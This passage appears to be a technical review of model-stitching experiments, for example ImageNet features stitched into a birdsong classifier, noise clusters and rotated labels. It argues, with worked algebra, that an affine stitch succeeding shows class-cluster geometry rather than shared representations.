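A difference in rank shows that two sets of activations differ, but not that they carry different cues. Stitching the Digit network to itself also changed the rank, even though the sender and receiver had learned exactly the same thing. Smith and colleagues warn that equal ranks would not show equivalence either, since two sets of activations can vary in the same number of directions but not in the same ones.

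### Other stitches and other networks

An overly flexible stitch might explain the results, so Smith and colleagues restricted it. They added an L1 penalty, which pushes the stitch's weights towards zero, to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{BCE}} + \lambda \lVert \theta_S \rVert_1,$$

where $L_{\mathrm{BCE}}$ is the classification loss, $\theta_S$ stands for the weights of the stitch and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a sender trained on background colour and a receiver trained on digits still reached at least 99.9% at all six joins tested. Without any penalty on the weights, accuracy was above 99% everywhere.

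With $\lambda = 0.1$ the stitch began to fail, falling to 60% at one join and 66% at another. But the same penalty also damaged the colour network when it was stitched to itself. At four of the six joins, the colour network worked better with the digit receiver than with its own late layers. None of the penalty strengths tested reliably blocked the mismatched pair while letting the matched one through.

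Smith and colleagues also repeated the main experiment with VGG19, using four initialisations. Most senders matched or improved on the intact Digit receiver at all five joins. Some combinations did worse, but they consider this irrelevant because a test that sometimes passes networks that rely on different cues can't identify networks that rely on the same ones.

Results were more uneven for a small network modelled on LeNet, an early digit recogniser with two convolutional layers, each followed by pooling. The receiver was trained on greyscale digits, and one of the senders on plain patches of colour. The table gives accuracy in per cent, to be compared with a reference accuracy of 88.2%.

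| Sender | First convolution | First pooling | Second convolution | Second pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour patches | 76.9 | 76.7 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Correlated | 79.1 | 78.7 | 93.2 | 92.9 |

Both senders are stitch-compatible at the last two joins, but neither is at the first two. The sender trained without digits does better at the deeper joins than the one trained on digits and colours together. Smith and colleagues trained these stitches for only ten passes through the data and think longer training could reveal more compatible layers. Athanasiadis and colleagues later found that networks relying on different cues could also be stitched on CIFAR-10 photographs, with small pixel patterns as the shortcut.

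### Leaked shape or colour?

A Colour sender and a Digit receiver could reach 99.9% together in two ways. The sender may pass on the digit's shape even though it never uses shape itself, in which case the receiver recognises digits as usual. The result then correctly shows that the sender's activations contain what the receiver needs, but not that the sender relies on it. Alternatively, the stitch may turn colours into activations that the receiver's late layers happen to sort correctly, which makes the combined model a colour classifier. In that case, the stitch has made the receiver respond to a cue it was trained to ignore.

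Leakage is possible because a network can retain information about features it doesn't rely on. Hermann and Lampinen trained networks on images that combined shapes, textures and colours, with only one of these features predicting the label. They tested whether a linear classifier could read the other features from the networks' activations. Training had partly suppressed these features, more so in the later layers, but the classifier still read them at better than chance. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similar result for AlexNet, which classifies mostly by texture. A linear classifier reading AlexNet's convolutional layers identified the shape in an image 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6%.

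The Colour-Only sender doesn't close this gap. It learned from images without digits, but the stitching data still contains them, and even an untrained network can preserve information about their shapes. Smith and colleagues ran greyscale digits through untrained ResNet-18 networks, and a linear classifier could identify 98% of the digits from the activations before the first block and 83% from those before the final layer. They acknowledge this objection and therefore later used stitching data without digits.

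Several results nevertheless suggest that colour accounts for much of the stitched networks' performance. Colour is easier to decode than shape, and Hermann and Lampinen could decode it perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. When colour and shape both predicted the label, the networks they trained represented colour far better than shape. Both cues also predict the label when a stitch is trained on Correlated images, and an affine map should most easily use a cue that is linearly decodable. The LeNet-like results are consistent with this, because shape should be most intact near the input and a model that depended on leaked shape should therefore do best at the first joins, but the colour sender did best at the later ones.

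Even an untrained sender can pass a stitching test when the data contain an easy shortcut. Smith and colleagues stitched randomly initialised ResNet-18 senders to the Digit receiver with Correlated data. The stitched networks outperformed both the intact receiver and the receiver stitched to itself, though they did worse than those with trained Colour senders. In the control by Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, an untrained sender failed at the later layers, but that result does not carry over to data with such a shortcut.

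The choice of stitching data seems to matter most. With Digit images, where only shape predicts the label, an untrained VGG19 sender did worse at deeper cuts, as in the original control. With Correlated images, it outperformed the receiver's own layers.

### A test with conflicting cues

Shape and colour predict the same answers on Correlated images, so accuracy on them can't show which cue the stitched model uses. Geirhos and colleagues made the same point about stars and moons. An image in which the cues disagree would distinguish them. For example, if a 7 appears on the background colour that goes with 3, a model that answers 7 is using shape, and one that answers 3 is using colour.

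Such a test would need no new images. The Digit and Colour datasets pair digits and backgrounds at random, so if all ten colours are equally common, the digit and the colour indicate different classes in about nine in ten images. One could train the stitch on Correlated images as before, run the stitched model on these mixed images, and count how often it predicts the digit, the colour's class or neither. If the model with a Colour sender mostly predicted the digit, leaked shape would explain its success. If it mostly predicted the colour's class, the high accuracy would not show whether the two networks share information.

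The same test should be run on the self-stitched Digit network. The intact network classifies images by digit, whatever the background. If it classified them by colour after self-stitching, the stitch alone would have caused the change, because the sender and receiver are the same network.

The robot study by Gerigk and colleagues is a good model for the design. In training, they paired each instruction with its own camera viewpoint. In the test, they swapped the pairings and counted separately how often the robot carried out the instruction and how often it attempted the task that went with the viewpoint. Models trained on the same data behaved differently. SmolVLA, a small robot-control model, never followed the viewpoint, while a version of it built on a different pretrained vision-language model often did. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026)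 defines a shortcut partly by a model's performance on conflicting examples.

The best-known conflict tests combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, but *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that the texture in these images also carries colour and fragments of shape. White digits on flat colours largely avoid that problem. Colour would still be much easier to recognise than a handwritten digit, though, and *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) warns that unequal cues can distort the result. The same paper shows that the two rates should be reported separately, because a model that gets 80% of shapes and 20% of textures right has the same shape-to-texture ratio as one that gets 8% and 2%, even though it is far more sensitive to both.

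No one appears to have tested the stitched coloured-digit networks on images where colour and shape conflict. Athanasiadis and colleagues came closest, using networks trained on ordinary photographs. They added a small marker for each class to the stitching data only, so neither network had been trained on the markers. Stitches trained by task loss matching used the markers, and the stitched models did worse on clean photographs. A stitch can therefore introduce a cue that neither network has learned, which makes it more plausible that the stitched digit models rely on colour. But in the coloured-digit experiment, each cue had already been learned by one of the networks, and the receiver's late layers were trained on shape, so those layers might still favour shape when the cues conflict.

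## Can networks trained on unrelated tasks and kinds of data be stitched together?

A small stitching layer can join networks trained on unrelated tasks, even when one learned from photographs and the other from pictures of sound. But the successes come from a very easy task or from joining the networks near the receiving network's output, and some depend on the choice of baseline.

Smith and colleagues first paired colour with digits again, this time using stitching data that contained no digits so that it could not leak information about their shapes.

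### Colour patches into a digit classifier

The receiver was a ResNet-18 trained on greyscale digits, with each image copied into three channels so that the network could also take colour images. On its own, it classified 99.0% of digits correctly. The sender was the Colour-Only network. Smith and colleagues assigned each colour to a digit output and trained the stitch on colour patches. The stitched model reached 100% accuracy at every join.

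This is surprising because a flat patch of colour produces almost the same activations at every position of the grid, apart from effects at the edges, and the stitch can't add variation between positions. The late layers had learned to recognise arrangements of pen strokes, yet they produced ten different answers from nearly uniform grids.

But training the sender on colours made no measurable difference. The same kind of receiver also reached 100% at every join with an untrained sender, and so did the digit network stitched to itself. The task is very easy, since a linear classifier could read the colour perfectly from untrained ResNet-18 networks at all six cuts that Smith and colleagues tried.

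The comparison of 100% with 99.0% is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the sender. But the receiver's late layers did sort inputs that contain no digits, so a working stitch does not establish that the two networks encode shared information.

The reverse pairing was harder. Smith and colleagues used a Colour-Only receiver, with greyscale digits as the stitching data. The sender trained on digits did best, followed by an untrained sender and then the Colour-Only network stitched to itself. The sender's training mattered here because random layers preserve digits less well than colours.

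### Photographs into a birdsong classifier

Smith and colleagues then moved to ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, and to real data. They trained the receiver to recognise ten classes of bird from recordings in the xeno-canto collection. They first turned each recording into a spectrogram, an image that shows which sound frequencies are present at each moment. The network started from random weights, so it had never processed a photograph. It classified 77.98% of the recordings correctly. (The original manuscript gave a higher figure by mistake, but the correction changes none of the verdicts.)

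The sender was a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For stitching data, they used the first ten ImageNet classes, which in the usual order are seven kinds of fish and three birds (cock, hen and ostrich). Each class stood for one of the ten birdsong outputs, so the stitched model was right about a photograph of a shark if it chose the birdsong class that sharks stood for. (Smith and colleagues describe the join both ways round in their text, but the figures in their table fit an ImageNet sender and a birdsong receiver.)

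Accuracy rose from 15.4% at the join before the first residual block to 88.4% at the join before the final linear layer. Only the last join beats the baseline of 77.98%. There the receiver supplies just one linear layer, so the stitched network amounts to a linear classifier on the sender's features. The high accuracy is unsurprising, because an ImageNet network has already learned to separate sharks from hens.

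The join before the fifth block would be better evidence, and there the result is too close to call. The stitched model got 75.6%, which is 2.4 points short. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class. If Smith and colleagues tested on those, they had 500 photographs, and a score near 76% has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.756 \times 0.244}{500}} \approx 0.019,$$

or 1.9 points. The birdsong baseline has an error of its own, so the shortfall could easily be chance. (By top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the five highest scores, this join does pass, with 98.6% against 96.07%. With only ten classes, though, random guessing gets 50% by that measure.)

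The stitched model did much worse at earlier joins, where the birdsong layers do most of the processing. It scored 46.2% when joined before the fourth block and 25.0% or less at earlier joins, compared with 10% for guessing. These low scores are uncertain because Smith and colleagues ran each ResNet-50 experiment once and trained every stitch for 20 passes through the data at the same learning rate, without tuning. A better-trained stitch might succeed at an earlier join.

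The birdsong result is therefore less dramatic than its description suggests, but it is still hard to reconcile with the view that cross-modal stitching works because of shared concepts. Researchers had already connected image networks to language models, where a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" have the same subject. In the birdsong case, there is no such link between a shark and the arbitrarily chosen birdsong class.

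### Ordinary and stylised photographs

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made Stylized ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This mostly preserves the outlines of objects, but the texture no longer indicates the class. To check this, they tested a network that can use only 9×9-pixel patches. Its top five answers included the right class for 70.0% of images when it was trained and tested on ordinary photographs, but only 10.0% when it was trained and tested on stylised ones.

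They also tested networks on images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. When a ResNet-50 named one of the two objects, it went by shape 22% of the time if it was trained on ordinary ImageNet and 81% if it was trained on Stylized ImageNet.

Smith and colleagues stitched these two networks in both directions. The networks learned the same 1,000 labels from versions of the same photographs, so their tasks are related. The experiment is closer to a repeat of the coloured-digit experiment with natural images.

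When the ImageNet network was the sender, the stitching data were ordinary photographs. The intact stylised network classifies 60.2% of these correctly, although it never trained on them. The stitched model was slightly less accurate than that at the first two joins, but it reached 61.5% at the join before the third block and 74.3% before the final layer. The joins before the third and fourth blocks, where it beat the intact network by 1.4 and 5.1 points, are the most interesting because much of the receiver still runs after them.

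Smith and colleagues take this as further evidence that stitching can't distinguish networks with different biases. But I expect some of the gain came about because the stitch, unlike the receiver, was trained on ordinary photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues' results show how much familiarity with ordinary photographs helps. Training the same architecture on stylised and ordinary images together raised its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 60.2% to 74.6%. Because that training adjusted every weight, the gain is only a rough guide to what a stitch could do. Stitching the stylised network to itself on ordinary photographs would measure the effect directly, but Smith and colleagues report no such control for ResNet-50.

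In the other direction, the stylised network was the sender, the ImageNet network was the receiver, and the stitching data were stylised images. Accuracy rose from 10.6% to 49.2%, far below the ImageNet network's 76.1% on its own task. Smith and colleagues count this as a failure.

The intact stylised network classifies only 56.2% of stylised images correctly, so a model built on its features could not realistically have reached the 76.1% target. Missing that target therefore does not show that stitching detected the difference in bias. At the last join, the stitched model reaches 49.2%, about 88% of the sender's accuracy. Smith and colleagues attribute the failure to the sender's poor performance and suggest that a better stylised network might have passed.

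The two results together also do not show that ImageNet features contain everything in the stylised features but not the reverse. Almudévar and Ortega require such a comparison to use stitches in both directions on one shared task, but here the images changed along with the direction. The missing experiment is a stylised sender stitched to an ImageNet receiver, with both stitching and testing done on ordinary photographs.

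### How the verdict depends on the baseline

A stitched model has one obvious baseline when both networks were trained on the same task, but two when the tasks differ: the receiver's accuracy on its own task, and its accuracy on the sender's task without a stitch. The table gives both baselines for the three ResNet-50 pairs, and the stitched models' top-1 accuracy in per cent.

| | ImageNet → birdsong | ImageNet → stylised | Stylised → ImageNet |
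|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver on the sender's task | 6.6 | 60.2 | 7.2 |
| Stitched before block 1 | 15.4 | 58.4 | 10.6 |
| Before block 2 | 19.0 | 58.6 | 11.2 |
| Before block 3 | 25.0 | 61.5 | 17.6 |
| Before block 4 | 46.2 | 65.3 | 30.3 |
| Before block 5 | 75.6 | 70.4 | 45.5 |
| Before the linear layer | 88.4 | 74.3 | 49.2 |
| Receiver on its own task | 78.0 | 56.2 | 76.1 |

The three pairs pass at six, four and six of the six joins when the baseline is the receiver's score on the sender's task. They pass at one, six and none when the baseline is the receiver's score on its own task. The third pair, Stylised-to-ImageNet, therefore passes at every join or at none depending on the baseline, with no change in the networks. Smith and colleagues use the higher of the two baselines for each pair, which leaves one, four and none.

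The usual method tests the intact receiver and the stitched model on the same task, so the more literal extension uses the receiver's score on the sender's task as the baseline. For unrelated tasks this baseline is far too low, because almost any stitch that learns something will beat it. The birdsong network scored 6.6% on the photographs, no better than guessing, because nothing in its training connected sharks with any particular output.

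Almudévar and Ortega's theory makes the problem visible. They show that, for a given receiver and family of stitches, the usable information about the label that the receiver's activations add to the sender's is

$$\max\big(0,\; \mathcal{L}(F) - \mathcal{L}(B)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}(F)$ is the loss of the best stitched model and $\mathcal{L}(B)$ is the loss of the intact receiver on the same data. If the receiver is hopeless at the task, $\mathcal{L}(B)$ is large and the expression is zero for nearly any sender. Their accuracy ratio for this direction would be 88.4 / 6.6, or about 13, where 1 is meant to be the maximum.

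The receiver's score on its own task is harder to beat, but using it as the baseline removes the practical meaning that Bansal and colleagues valued in the stitching penalty's units. The birdsong pair's penalty at the last join is −10.4 points, which is the error rate on images of fish and poultry minus the error rate on birdsong. This doesn't mean that ImageNet layers would improve a birdsong classifier, since no one tested the stitched model on recordings.

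A third reference point is the sender's score on its own task. Athanasiadis and colleagues plot both intact networks, with the receiver at one end of the curve and the sender at the other. With an ImageNet sender, accuracy ranges from about the receiver's 60.2% to nearly the sender's 76.1%. With a stylised sender, it ranges from a little above the receiver's 7.2% to within 7 points of the sender's 56.2%. The more of the sender the stitched model contains, the closer it gets to the sender's accuracy. This pattern could arise without a shared representation, as long as the sender gradually separates its own classes and the receiver preserves that separation.

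Athanasiadis and colleagues also prefer to measure how often the stitched model agrees with the intact receiver, rather than how often it is right. The birdsong pair would score very poorly on this measure. If the reported accuracies refer to the same photographs, both models are right on at most 6.6% of them and both are wrong on at most 11.6%, the share that the stitched model gets wrong. Their top answers therefore agree on at most about 18% of the photographs, even at the join where the pair counts as stitch-compatible.

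Smith and colleagues warn that networks can make the same decision based on different evidence. This warning fits the coloured digits better than the birdsong experiment, where the two networks had no decisions in common until the experimenters matched up their labels. Smith and colleagues base their claims on the controlled digit experiments and use the ResNet-50 results as supporting evidence, which seems appropriate.

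### Clothes into digits

The remaining experiments used autoencoders, networks that learn to copy their input. An encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called its code, and a decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Stitching joins one network's encoder to another's decoder.

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, had already exchanged encoders and decoders between autoencoders trained on the same images from different random starts. They described each image by how similar its code was to the codes of a fixed set of reference images, and trained the decoders to work from those similarities, so they needed no trained stitch. Both networks had learned to copy the same kind of image, so the researchers could measure the error against the known correct output. Averaged over four datasets, the exchange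 raised the error from 2.78 to 8.16 on their scale, compared with a rise from 1.58 to 100.56 with ordinary codes.

Smith and colleagues joined encoders and decoders trained on different images. One encoder was trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags, and another on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The decoder was trained on MNIST digits. They froze everything except a stitch between the 128-number codes. A picture of a coat has no correct digit, so they had to invent a target, and they tried two ways to do it.

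In the class mapping, they paired each class of clothing with a digit, for instance bags with 0 and coats with 1. During training, each coat got a randomly chosen picture of a 1 as its partner, and the loss was the squared distance between the stitched model's output and that partner. If $D$ is the output for a given coat, $Y$ is its random partner and $\mu$ is the average picture of a 1, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert D - Y \rVert^2 = \lVert D - \mu \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert Y - \mu \rVert^2.$$

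The stitch can't affect the last term, so the best it can do is produce the average image of a 1 for every coat. Smith and colleagues did get blurry digits, and they give the same explanation. The stitched network is in effect a ten-way classifier whose outputs are images of digits.

The embedding mapping uses no class labels. For each batch, the stitch transforms the clothing codes $e_i$, and an algorithm pairs them one-to-one with digit codes $d_j$ so that the total distance is as small as possible. The loss is then

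$$\min_{\pi} \sum_i \big\lVert s(e_i) - d_{\pi(i)} \big\rVert^2,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all possible pairings. Training moves the whole cloud of clothing codes onto the cloud of digit codes. The outputs were clearer than with the class mapping, and both methods produced recognisable digits from clothes and from photographs.

Digit-like output is weak evidence about the encoder, because both losses reward digits and the decoder has learned to draw nothing else. If a stitch output the code of one particular 7 for every input, the decoder would draw an excellent 7 for every coat, shoe and aeroplane. Both losses discourage this, but someone looking at a single picture couldn't distinguish it from a real success. The embedding mapping also doesn't specify which digit a coat should become, so two nearly identical coats could turn into a 3 and an 8.

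Moschella and colleagues came across a version of this problem with variational autoencoders, whose training encourages every code in a certain region to produce a plausible image. When they exchanged encoders and decoders between these networks using ordinary codes, the average error rose from 2.84 to 91.27, but the outputs still looked like meaningful images of the wrong thing.

Smith and colleagues judged their autoencoders only by looking at example outputs. A digit classifier could measure the accuracy of the class mapping by counting how often coats become 1s. For the embedding mapping, it could show whether pictures of the same kind of clothing tend to become the same digit. An untrained encoder would be a useful control for both mappings, as it was for the colour patches. If it also produced clear digits, the pictures would be weak evidence of what the clothing encoder had learned.

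## Why can an affine layer join networks that share no task?

A trained classifier groups its activations by class, and an affine map can often move those groups to where the receiver's late layers will classify them as required, whatever the groups originally represented. Smith and colleagues propose this explanation for their results and find it more plausible than the idea that a photograph network and a birdsong network share an understanding of reality. They support it with experiments but don't derive it. Elementary algebra gives a derivation that is exact at the last stitching point but incomplete at earlier ones.

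### Class clusters

A class cluster is a group of activation vectors that belong to one class and lie apart from those of other classes. Training encourages such clusters because a classifier's final layer is linear, so it can separate classes only with flat boundaries. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) documents the extreme case, which appears when training continues after the network has stopped making mistakes on its training examples. In the last layer before the classifier, the activations of each class shrink towards their average, the class's centroid. The centroids move until they are all equally far apart, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron. The paper tracks the shrinkage with

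$$\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{+}\big),$$

where $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary around their own centroid, $\Sigma_B$ describes how the centroids vary, $C$ is the number of classes and $^{+}$ marks the pseudoinverse, a generalised matrix inverse. The value falls as training goes on.

Weaker clustering appears earlier in the network. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, 2023) reports some collapse in most hidden layers of the classifiers examined, typically more in deeper layers. Classes tightened almost entirely in the shallower layers, while the angles between their centroids kept growing with depth. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) derives a geometric law for this tightening in simplified networks without non-linearities.

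Almudévar and Ortega's one-way condition requires only that the sender carry the receiver's information about the label, provided that the stitch can be any function and the receiver's late layers make the best possible use of their input. Well-separated clusters identify the label, so an unrestricted stitch could always use them. An affine stitch is much more limited, and whether it can use them depends on where the networks are joined.

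### The last join

At the last join only a linear classifier remains of the receiver. Let it compute the scores $Wt + c$ from its input $t$, with one row of $W$ per class. Let $a$ be the sender's activations, and let $Pa + p$ be any linear classifier on them, for instance the best one for the stitching data. If $W$ has full row rank, meaning that no row is a combination of the others, then $WW^{+}$ is the identity matrix. Choose the stitch $t = Sa + s$ with

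$$S = W^{+}P, \qquad s = W^{+}(p - c).$$

The stitched model then computes

$$W(Sa + s) + c = WW^{+}Pa + WW^{+}(p - c) + c = Pa + p.$$

The stitch replaces the receiver's classifier with the chosen one. Every stitched model at this join is also a linear classifier on the sender's activations, so the set of stitched models is identical to the set of linear classifiers on those activations. The best achievable accuracy therefore depends only on the sender and the stitching data, and random numbers in $W$ would work as well as the receiver's trained weights.

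Full row rank requires at least as many activations as classes. A ResNet-18 digit classifier has 512 activations for ten classes, and an ImageNet ResNet-50 has 2,048 for 1,000. Under complete neural collapse, the rank of $W$ would be one short of full, because its rows would line up with the centred class means, which sum to zero. $WW^{+}$ would then only subtract the average score from every class's score, which doesn't change the classifier's answer.

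Experiments are consistent with the algebra. Hernandez and colleagues stitched trained CIFAR-10 networks to untrained ones as a control. Most combinations failed, but some with a trained sender and an untrained receiver reached high accuracy when stitched near the end of the network. When Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched networks that relied on different cues, the standard method gave high similarity in every architecture they tried, including transformers, at least at the penultimate layer.

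The algebra also changes the interpretation of one failure among the ResNet-50 pairs. The stylised sender reached only 49.2% with the ImageNet receiver at the last join, against 56.2% with its own final layer. If that layer replaces $P$ and $p$, the formula gives a stitch that also scores 56.2%, provided that the ImageNet classifier's weights have sufficient rank. The 7-point gap is therefore not evidence that the two networks are incompatible, and probably comes from the stitch's short, untuned training. If we ignore batch normalisation, this training is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, but it can still stop too early.

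### Moving clusters at earlier joins

At earlier joins, the rest of the receiver is non-linear, so a stitch cannot simply cancel it. But the stitch may still be able to map each of the sender's clusters to a place where the receiver gives the required output.

Take three classes in two dimensions. The sender's centroids are $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Suppose that the receiver's late layers recognise their own three classes by whether a point lies nearest to $(4,4)$, $(-4,4)$ or $(0,-4)$. The stitch

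$$S = \begin{pmatrix} -8 & -4 \\ 0 & -8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad s = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

sends each centroid to its target. The centroid $(0,0)$ goes to $s = (4,4)$. For $(1,0)$, add the first column of $S$ to get $(-4,4)$, and for $(0,1)$ add the second to get $(0,-4)$.

Now rotate the targets, so that the sender's first class must count as the receiver's second, its second as the third and its third as the first. The offset has to be the new target of $(0,0)$, which is $(-4,4)$. The columns are the differences between the other two targets and that one, $(0,-4) - (-4,4) = (4,-8)$ and $(4,4) - (-4,4) = (8,0)$. The new stitch is

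$$S' = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 8 \\ -8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad s' = \begin{pmatrix} -4 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It works exactly as well as the old one, even though every class now has a different partner, because the calculation doesn't depend on what the classes are.

Real clusters have some width. If an activation differs from its centroid by $\varepsilon$, the stitched activation differs from its target by $S\varepsilon$. Both matrices above stretch a vector by a factor of at most about 10.2. The closest pair of targets is 8 apart, so a point stays nearest to its own target if it ends up less than 4 away, which holds for any $\varepsilon$ shorter than 0.39. Points in wider clusters may end up nearer to another target. For comparison, the sender's clusters would begin to touch at a radius of 0.5.

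The general version has the same form. Write the differences between the sender's centroids and the first centroid $\mu_1$ as the columns of a matrix $M$, and the corresponding differences between the targets and the first target $\tau_1$ as the columns of $T$. If the columns of $M$ are linearly independent,

$$S = TM^{+}, \qquad s = \tau_1 - S\mu_1$$

sends every centroid to its target, wherever the targets are. This requires at most one more class than there are activations, the same limit that *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) gives for a perfectly symmetrical arrangement of centroids. With ten classes there are 3,628,800 ways to pair the sender's classes with the receiver's, and a suitable affine map exists for every one of them.

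If the centroids in each network are all equally far apart, no pairing is harder than another. Any reordering of the corners of a regular tetrahedron can be produced by a rotation or a reflection, and the same is true in higher dimensions, so every pairing stretches the clusters equally. A stitch restricted to rotation, reflection and uniform scaling could still join such networks.

### The limits of a 1×1 convolution

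The formula assumes a stitch that can combine all the activations at a join. A 1×1 convolution can't, because it applies one small affine map at every position of the grid. Before the second residual block of their ResNet-18, Smith and colleagues had 64 channels on a 7×7 grid. To send ten centroids exactly to ten targets, each output channel would have to satisfy one equation per class and position:

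$$w \cdot \mu_{k,uv} + b = \tau_{k,uv}, \qquad k = 1,\dots,10, \quad u,v = 1,\dots,7.$$

Here $\mu_{k,uv}$ holds the 64 channel values of class $k$'s centroid at position $(u,v)$, and $\tau_{k,uv}$ is the target value there. This gives 490 equations in 65 unknowns, the 64 weights in $w$ and the offset $b$. The equations generally have no exact solution. If the target pattern is unrelated to the sender's, the best fit captures only about 64/489, or 13%, of its variation. A stitch that could mix positions would have 3,137 unknowns and only ten equations per output, so it could match the centroids easily.

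So exact matching can't explain success at these joins, but task loss matching doesn't require it. The receiver classifies an input correctly whenever the activations fall in the region of its input space where the right class gets the highest score. The stitch therefore has to map each of the ten class centroids into the region for its class. This requires satisfying nine inequalities per class, or 90 in total, instead of 31,360 equations across the 64 output channels. The stitch has 4,160 adjustable parameters for satisfying the inequalities.

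This count makes success plausible but does not prove it, because the inequalities are non-linear and some regions might be unreachable by any 1×1 convolution. Whether a stitch exists at an early or middle join therefore has to be tested experimentally.

The colour patches from the earlier experiment are a special case because their activations are nearly uniform across the grid, so each class has roughly one vector instead of 49 different ones. An affine map can then send the ten colours to any ten uniform grids, as long as the ten vectors are in general position.

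Balogh and Jelasity tested whether task loss matching reproduces the receiver's usual activations. They trained ResNet-18s and small vision transformers on CIFAR-10. For each layer, they trained a detector to distinguish the network's normal activations from those produced by unrelated images. They then ran the detectors on activations from stitches within one network and between networks. A score of 0.5 means a detector can't distinguish stitched activations from normal ones, and 1 means it always can. Many scores were close to 1, although most of the stitched models were very accurate. Some stitches between a layer and itself produced abnormal activations, even though training started from the identity map, which leaves activations unchanged.

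Hernandez and colleagues had looked for the same effect two years earlier with a cruder measure, the squared distance between the stitch's output and the receiver's own activations. This distance was usually larger for stitches trained on the task than for stitches trained to match activations directly, but the difference was smaller than the researchers had predicted, and they left the question open. The detectors give stronger evidence because they learn which departures from normal activations matter, while squared distance weights all directions equally.

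Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers and also often found high functional similarity where one layer's activations poorly predicted the other's. None of these three studies was designed to examine networks with unrelated tasks, but they show that high accuracy doesn't require the receiver's normal activations, which the clustering explanation assumes at early and middle joins.

### Random clusters in place of a sender

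If the stitch exploits clusters, it should work without a sender. Smith and colleagues tested this by generating artificial activations. For each class, they drew one random vector of the right size for the join, with every coordinate between 0 and 1. They then added noise to that vector, with a cluster radius of 0.1, to make 6,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples per class. They used no images or early layers and did not deliberately give the activation maps any spatial structure.

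The ResNet-18 digit classifier sorted ten such clusters well enough to count as stitch-compatible. A harder test used 1,000 clusters and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Accuracy on the clusters was 4.8% with the join before block 1, 4.1% before block 2, 96.6% before block 3, and 100% from block 4 onwards. The same network classifies 76.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

The 100% score at the last join follows from linear algebra, because a thousand tight random clusters in 2,048 dimensions are linearly separable and any receiver with a full-rank classifier could reach it. The scores at the joins before blocks 3 and 4 are the more significant finding. Much of the ImageNet network still runs after those joins, and it keeps a thousand kinds of noise apart and gives each one its assigned label. Shared content can't explain this result, because the activations contain no information about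 objects, textures or anything else in the world.

The two failures were at early joins, where the clusters were just as tight as at the late ones, so clustering alone isn't sufficient. One likely reason for the failures is the restriction on the stitch. The input to ResNet-50's first residual block has 64 channels on a 56×56 grid, which would mean about 3.1 million equations for 65 unknowns. But exact matching is also impossible on the network's final 7×7 grid, so comparing equations with unknowns isn't enough to predict where stitching begins to work. Smith and colleagues suggest that somewhat longer training might make the early joins work.

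Their VGG19 experiments also suggest that grid size matters. Stitching the noise into receivers trained on digits worked, but receivers trained on colour gave very uneven results. At one early join, the worst of them scored between 40% and 80%, depending on the random start. That join has 64 maps of 32×32, each with about 21 times as many numbers as a 7×7 map in ResNet-18. Smith and colleagues mention the larger grid as a possible cause, along with VGG19's lack of skip connections. Stitching was easier with fewer clusters. With two, the ImageNet receiver reached 100% after one pass through the data.

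They then widened the clusters, using one join (before the third block of ResNet-18) and two receivers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Receiver | Intact, on its own task | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.9 | Radius 0.99 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 98 | 99.7 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 96.0 |
| Colour-Only | 100 | 99.8 | 97.8 | 96.3 | 96.6 |

Accuracy fell as the clusters widened, as the explanation predicts. Smith and colleagues attribute the fall to the clusters becoming less separable, but a rough calculation suggests that the clusters as a whole hardly overlap even at the largest radius. Two random centroids in $n$ dimensions are typically $\sqrt{n/6}$ apart. A standard ResNet-18 given 28×28 images has 128 maps of 4×4 at this join, so $n = 2{,}048$ and the distance is about 18. If the radius is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, as their algorithm implies,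 the centroids at radius 1.0 are still about 16 standard deviations apart after the algorithm clips every value to between 0 and 1. A linear classifier using all 2,048 numbers should make almost no mistakes.

The clusters do overlap at any single position of the grid. Each position has only 128 numbers, and there the centroids are about 4 standard deviations apart at radius 1.0, compared with about 8 at radius 0.5. The stitch works on one position at a time, and the frozen receiver must combine the positions, which it never learned to do for noise. So the experiment supports a narrower claim than the original one: the result depends on how well this stitch and this receiver can separate the clusters. The separability of the full activations can overstate that.

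### Rotated labels

Random clusters are artificial, so results from them may not apply to real networks. Smith and colleagues also ran a test that needs only one network and its own training data. They cut a trained ResNet-18 and stitched it back together with all the labels shifted by one, so the stitch had to make the receiver classify a 7 as an 8, an 8 as a 9 and so on. This is the step from $S$ to $S'$ in the three-class example.

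The intact network must represent a 7 and an 8 differently, since it tells them apart. If a stitch worked only when the sender's activations carried the content that the receiver normally associates with its answer, this stitch should fail. But it succeeded at the later joins for networks trained on greyscale digits, plain colours and coloured digits. For one digit network, every possible shift gave similar curves except a shift of zero, which keeps the true labels.

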